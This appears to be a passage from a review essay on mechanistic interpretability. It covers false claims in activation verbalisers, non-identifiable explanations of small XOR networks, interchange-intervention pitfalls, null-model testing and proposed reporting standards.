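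The oracle's own activations still contained the information, since a simple classifier could identify the word from them. Undoing the extra training in the oracle's middle layers partly restored the answer. The affected oracles were often confident in a wrong word. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only five words and one base model, so it is unclear how common this problem is. But their result means that an auditor can't treat an oracle's failure to mention something as evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

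### Attempts to reduce false claims

Lek and colleagues traced part of the autoencoder's problem to the way it treats uncertainty. Several activations may fit one explanation, and the reconstructor has to give a single guess. If activations and guesses all have length 1, then

smallest possible average loss = 2 − 2 × length of the average of the activations that fit

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The loss therefore stays at 2, and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

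Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" in the explanation to recover "right". The reward now depends on the whole distribution of activations that fit an explanation, rather than only on their average.

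| Model | Unsupported claims, standard training | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard training | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The explanations remained useful and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't check claims against the text either. Lek and colleagues add that the runs differed in other ways, so the new objective may not account for all of the improvement.

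Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, directly reward accuracy about the input. Their system, AVPO, reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions using only the reconstruction. Training favours reconstructions that preserve the original's gist, details, names and numbers. AVPO beat the best earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about the gist and 9.3 on questions about details. After four or five rounds of training, however, 23–56% of its outputs were highly repetitive. AVPO is also trained to recover the input text, which limits its value to an auditor who already has the text and wants to know what the model did with it.

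Bauer and colleagues split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second half from activations in the first. Another model chose questions that would be hard to answer from the first half's text alone. This was the largest of several changes that together raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0. Its answers became more specific, but it still hallucinates frequently.

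Denamganaï proposes training autoencoders to prefer true explanations to closely matched false ones, but has not yet tried it. Šekrst and Geld want researchers to separate the parts of an explanation that identify an activation from claims about its role, and to publish a known rate of false claims alongside. To check a claim about a role, researchers could edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it hardly changes, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. Otherwise, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. A failed prediction wouldn't always refute the claim, since even the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

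## Whether the evidence can single out one explanation

One way to find out whether a network has a single good explanation is to list every candidate and test them all. Nobody could do this for a language model, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did it for networks with a handful of neurons. They were testing for identifiability, which means that only one explanation meets the usual criteria for a good one. In their main example, more than 45,000 explanations met the criteria perfectly.

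### Every explanation of a small network

The network in this example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues tried to explain it in both of the usual ways. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what the circuit's parts do, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that could carry out its steps.

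For the circuit-first approach, the researchers ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR without a mistake. They then interpreted each of these circuits by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and accepted an interpretation if the neurons' activations always agreed with their gates. The 85 circuits had 45,543 acceptable interpretations, an average of 535.8 each. For the algorithm-first approach, the researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match their steps perfectly with groups of neurons, including some for each algorithm.

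A second XOR network, which the paper describes in more detail, helps explain these numbers. One of its first-layer neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, least active when both are 1, and in between when the inputs differ. The neuron computes "not both" if any activation above the lowest level counts as "on", and "neither" if only the highest level does. Both labels fit the activations, and the choice between them changes the labels of later neurons.

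However, the explanations disagree less than the counts suggest. A single label, "number of inputs that are 0", would cover both readings of this neuron, but the researchers required every label to be a yes-or-no gate. They also tried 56 XOR formulas on the same network, and the four that matched perfectly form two pairs. Within each pair, the formulas differ only in swapping 0 and 1 at some steps. Some real ambiguity remains, because one pair has a redundant step that the other lacks, and either of two neurons can serve as the OR gate.

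As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it had less spare capacity.

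Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models may be different, but the researchers reasonably argue that anyone who claims this would have to show why.

### Interchange interventions

The algorithm-first approach used a stricter criterion than matching outputs, called interchange intervention accuracy. Take this algorithm for XOR:

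P = A or B
Q = not (A and B)
output = P and Q

Suppose a researcher thinks that one neuron holds Q. The test has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a source input, such as (0, 1). Record Q, which is 1, and the neuron's activation.
2. Start both again on a base input, such as (1, 1), for which Q would normally be 0.
3. Replace Q and the neuron's activation with the recorded values, and let both runs finish.
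4. Compare the outputs. The algorithm now gives 1 instead of 0, so the network should too.

The score is

interchange intervention accuracy = pairs of inputs with matching outputs / all pairs of inputs

Two binary inputs have four possible combinations of values, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs to test. For larger tasks, researchers test a random sample of pairs. The method is a form of activation patching in which researchers use the algorithm to predict the result of every patch. Even so, both XOR algorithms scored 100%, each at several places in the network.

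Researchers don't expect a variable to sit in a single neuron, so they first transform a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates, swap some of these, and transform the result back. They train the transformation to maximize the score. The transformation is usually linear, in effect a rotation, and using it means assuming that the network stores each variable along certain directions.

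*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the test is uninformative without this restriction. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some transformation matches the two perfectly, even if the network works quite differently. This holds under fairly mild assumptions, mainly that every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. Roughly speaking, the transformation can then recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variable itself and choose an activation that produces the required answer.

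Sutter and colleagues' proof covers only networks that solve the task, but their experiments also included networks that don't. They used sentences like those in the GPT-2 small study, in which two named people appear and one of them then gives or says something to the other. Their simple algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated. A flexible transformation scored 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. In the 410-million-parameter model, a flexible enough transformation scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear transformations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

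A high score can still be informative, because the proof shows only that a perfect transformation exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. On a simpler task, the score for one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with a flexible transformation, which the researchers attributed to the transformation being too small. But the perfect scores on random language models were measured on examples held out from training, so testing on new examples is not enough to rule out a misleading score. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the transformation should be. Restricting it to linear maps avoids the problem but would miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly.

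### When two pathways do the same job

A different kind of ambiguity arises when a network really does contain several mechanisms that can each produce a behaviour, like the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reduces this to a network with two internal parts:

A = X
B = X
output = A or B

The output always equals the input X, and a circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces it perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both, but there is no reason to choose A over B, since the two are interchangeable.

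Intervening on each part distinguishes the circuits. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both parts, which was eliminated earlier because smaller circuits were preferred, predicts every result.

Each extra intervention can only reduce the set of explanations that fit exactly. But in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the remaining explanations, because a second pathway might be active only in certain contexts.

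### The dead salmon and the random network

The paper's title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some produced positive results by chance.

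The AI version uses BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and found directions in its activations that correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove these correlations. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, also did better than chance on the random network, and this result is harder to dismiss.

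As with sparse autoencoders on random networks, the probe detects real differences between words, such as "terrible" and "wonderful", that survive the random layers. Its success is therefore not evidence that training taught BERT to represent sentiment.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes running the same method on null models, such as copies of the network with new random weights, and calculating

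p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of null models)

A small p means that null models rarely do as well. Twenty null models are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them does as well, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The researchers compared the trained networks with 100 random copies per task. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. On identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the token embeddings. On a third task, predicting the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations, the embeddings already explained about 45% of the variance. The trained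 layers improved on this only slightly, though the last ones clearly beat random layers.

Besides using random weights, researchers can create a null model by randomising a single block of the network, shuffling the correct answers, or using a partly trained version. Each tests something different, so researchers need to report which they chose. The proposal exempts exploratory work, which allows the qualitative evidence that Olah and Jermyn defend, as long as somebody tests the resulting hypothesis later.

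Null models address only some of the ways an explanation can fail. The paper distinguishes four:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the sample or the random seed | Uncorrected correlations with sentiment in a random BERT | Repeated runs and corrections for multiple comparisons |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A one-phrase label for a neuron with several unrelated meanings | Reporting the remaining error, or allowing other kinds of explanation |
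| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The readings of the XOR network | More informative interventions, or fewer permitted explanations |
| Mismatch between claim and measurement | The researchers measured something other than what they claim | A probe can predict sentiment, so the network is said to compute it | Null models and narrower claims |

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems. A trained XOR network could outperform every random copy and still fit thousands of explanations. In such a case, the researchers recommend reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

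### What stricter standards would require

Several other proposals try to make such gaps visible. In May 2026, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, suggested borrowing a rule from econometrics. Economists who claim that one thing causes another are expected to state the assumptions under which their data support the claim. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to

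1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section;
4. test each main assumption, or say what would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

For the circuit in GPT-2 small, the assumptions would be that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway, and that the difference in logits captures the behaviour. A large patching effect can't confirm the second assumption, because the effect might have come through a parallel pathway.

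Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, although six discussed assumptions in part. They also report finding no such section in a larger set of 30, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have seen a section in the main text. The case for listing assumptions doesn't depend on these counts, however. Lin and Liu are somewhat too critical of Wang and colleagues, whose completeness test directly addressed the first assumption and whose paper reported where the circuit failed that test.

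Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are concerned with what kind of explanation researchers should be looking for. In their definition, a mechanistic explanation must be

- *model-level*: about the network itself, not the software around it, such as search tools or the program that picks each word;
- *ontic*: about things that really exist in the network, not just useful fictions;
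- *causal-mechanistic*: a chain of steps from input to output without gaps;
- *falsifiable*: able to produce predictions that could turn out wrong.

By this definition, a label such as "curve detector" is at most part of an explanation. An attribution graph that freezes attention is also incomplete when the reader needs to know why a head attended to a particular word.

They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires a circuit to match only the network's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires it to match the intermediate activations as well. The stricter test might eliminate some of the 85 XOR circuits, because removing the rest of a network can change the activations of the part that remains. It wouldn't help choose between "not both" and "neither", which describe the same activations.

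When several valid explanations remain, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend comparing their virtues, above all simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes to it don't improve

log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

This gives a reason to reject the XOR formulas with a redundant step, because deleting the step makes them simpler and no less accurate. But it gives no reason to choose between two neurons that could serve equally well as the OR gate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly because the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. They are more critical of sparse autoencoders, since researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear reason. They also worry that listing a model's features could be like naming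 every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

When language models are used to explain scientific data, a single polished account can replace a set of explanations that all fit the evidence. McCormick (2026) calls this "narrative collapse" in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*. If two of those explanations give different answers to a question, any method that must return one answer will be wrong at least half the time in the worst case, however much data of the same kind it receives.

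McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with one another, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas appeared in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Inherited factors explain this ratio, but so do two weighted coins, one for shape and one for colour, that each give the more common trait three times in four. More crosses of the same type would never distinguish these explanations, but crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant would, because inheritance predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coins would still give 9:3:3:1.

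The comparison with interpretability is only an analogy, because McCormick is discussing scientists who observe indirect signs of a hidden process, whereas interpretability researchers can read and change every number in an open model. But these researchers often ask a language model for one label per feature or one account of an activation, which hides the alternatives. Listing possible causes isn't enough to solve this. McCormick wants authors to say which explanations are incompatible, which conclusions hold under all of them, and what evidence would distinguish between them.

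The table applies the four proposals to two earlier examples.

| Proposal | A "deception" feature | The name circuit in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Null models | Show that the label scores better than labels made the same way for a random network | Show that the circuit does better than circuits found in randomised copies |
| Disclosure of assumptions | Say whether the label claims an effect on the output, and why this direction is a unit in the model's computation | Say that no parallel pathway does the same job, and test this |
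| Criteria for mechanistic explanation | Connect the feature to the steps before and after it, and make predictions that could fail | Explain every step from the names to the answer, including the neurons |
| Reporting alternatives | List other labels that fit, such as "stories about liars", with texts that would separate them | List other circuits that fit, with interventions that would separate them |

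### Do explanations need to be unique?

The discussion so far assumes that having several explanations is a problem. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the idea that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Larger autoencoders split one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers often treat as a defect. Williams and colleagues reply that this is a defect only if one expects a single correct division. A broad feature might be better for steering a model and a narrow one for understanding a particular error.

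This account is convincing for some disputes, but not all. For example, the explanations of modular addition as waves and as Clocks or Pizzas partly described the same networks at different levels. But Méloux and colleagues fixed both the purpose and the level of description, and still found competing explanations. If two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, a difference of purpose can't make both predictions right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines the two views, arguing that researchers are free to choose their question, but how well an explanation answers it is then a matter of fact.

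Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic about uniqueness. They hold that a trained network contains an underlying explanation of its own behaviour and argue that there is only one. Even if they are right, a researcher still needs evidence that distinguishes this explanation from other candidates.

Pragmatists accept an explanation if it lets people predict and control the model, whether or not it is the only one. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and note that it can weaken some arguments. In the dispute over patching a single direction, for instance, Wu, Geiger and colleagues could answer that their method's explanations still let people predict and control the model's behaviour.

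However, prediction and control often depend on which explanation is right. In the network with two pathways, someone who believed that A alone produced the output might try to switch the behaviour off by removing A, and would fail because B still works. A pragmatist can accept this and ask for more testing, including in situations where the rival explanations lead to different predictions. That is sensible, but it requires most of the work that dropping uniqueness seemed to avoid. Testing whether an explanation is useful also requires a comparison with null models, since a random network can score well on a poorly designed benchmark.

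Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) take the most sceptical view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubting that short, readable accounts of large models exist at all. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while people can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. Shortening an account also means leaving out unusual cases, which often carry the risks.

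Hendrycks and Hiscott support this argument with two examples from the field. Researchers spent months finding part of a circuit in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, but the part they found worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule. They have used such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack.

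The argument from size is a good objection to summarising a whole model, but a weaker one to explaining particular procedures. The story about Dallas and Austin describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku can find a state's capital, and it doesn't need to list the capitals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that any explanation has a chosen level of precision, and that a rough one may be enough for monitoring or steering. They call their belief in human-understandable algorithms the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and admit that it is a conjecture and that the field can't succeed without it.

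Top-down methods also face the problem of rival explanations. A direction that makes a model more honest may be one of several with that effect, and the model may not normally use any of them. This matters less to someone who only wants to control the model, but they would still need to check that the control works in unfamiliar situations.

The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Since Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, Anthropic's researchers have used explanations of activations to trace Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data. The explanations were incomplete and partly unreliable, but they were enough to find this fault. They couldn't have shown that the model had no other faults, and a developer needs that kind of evidence to rule out rare dangerous behaviour.
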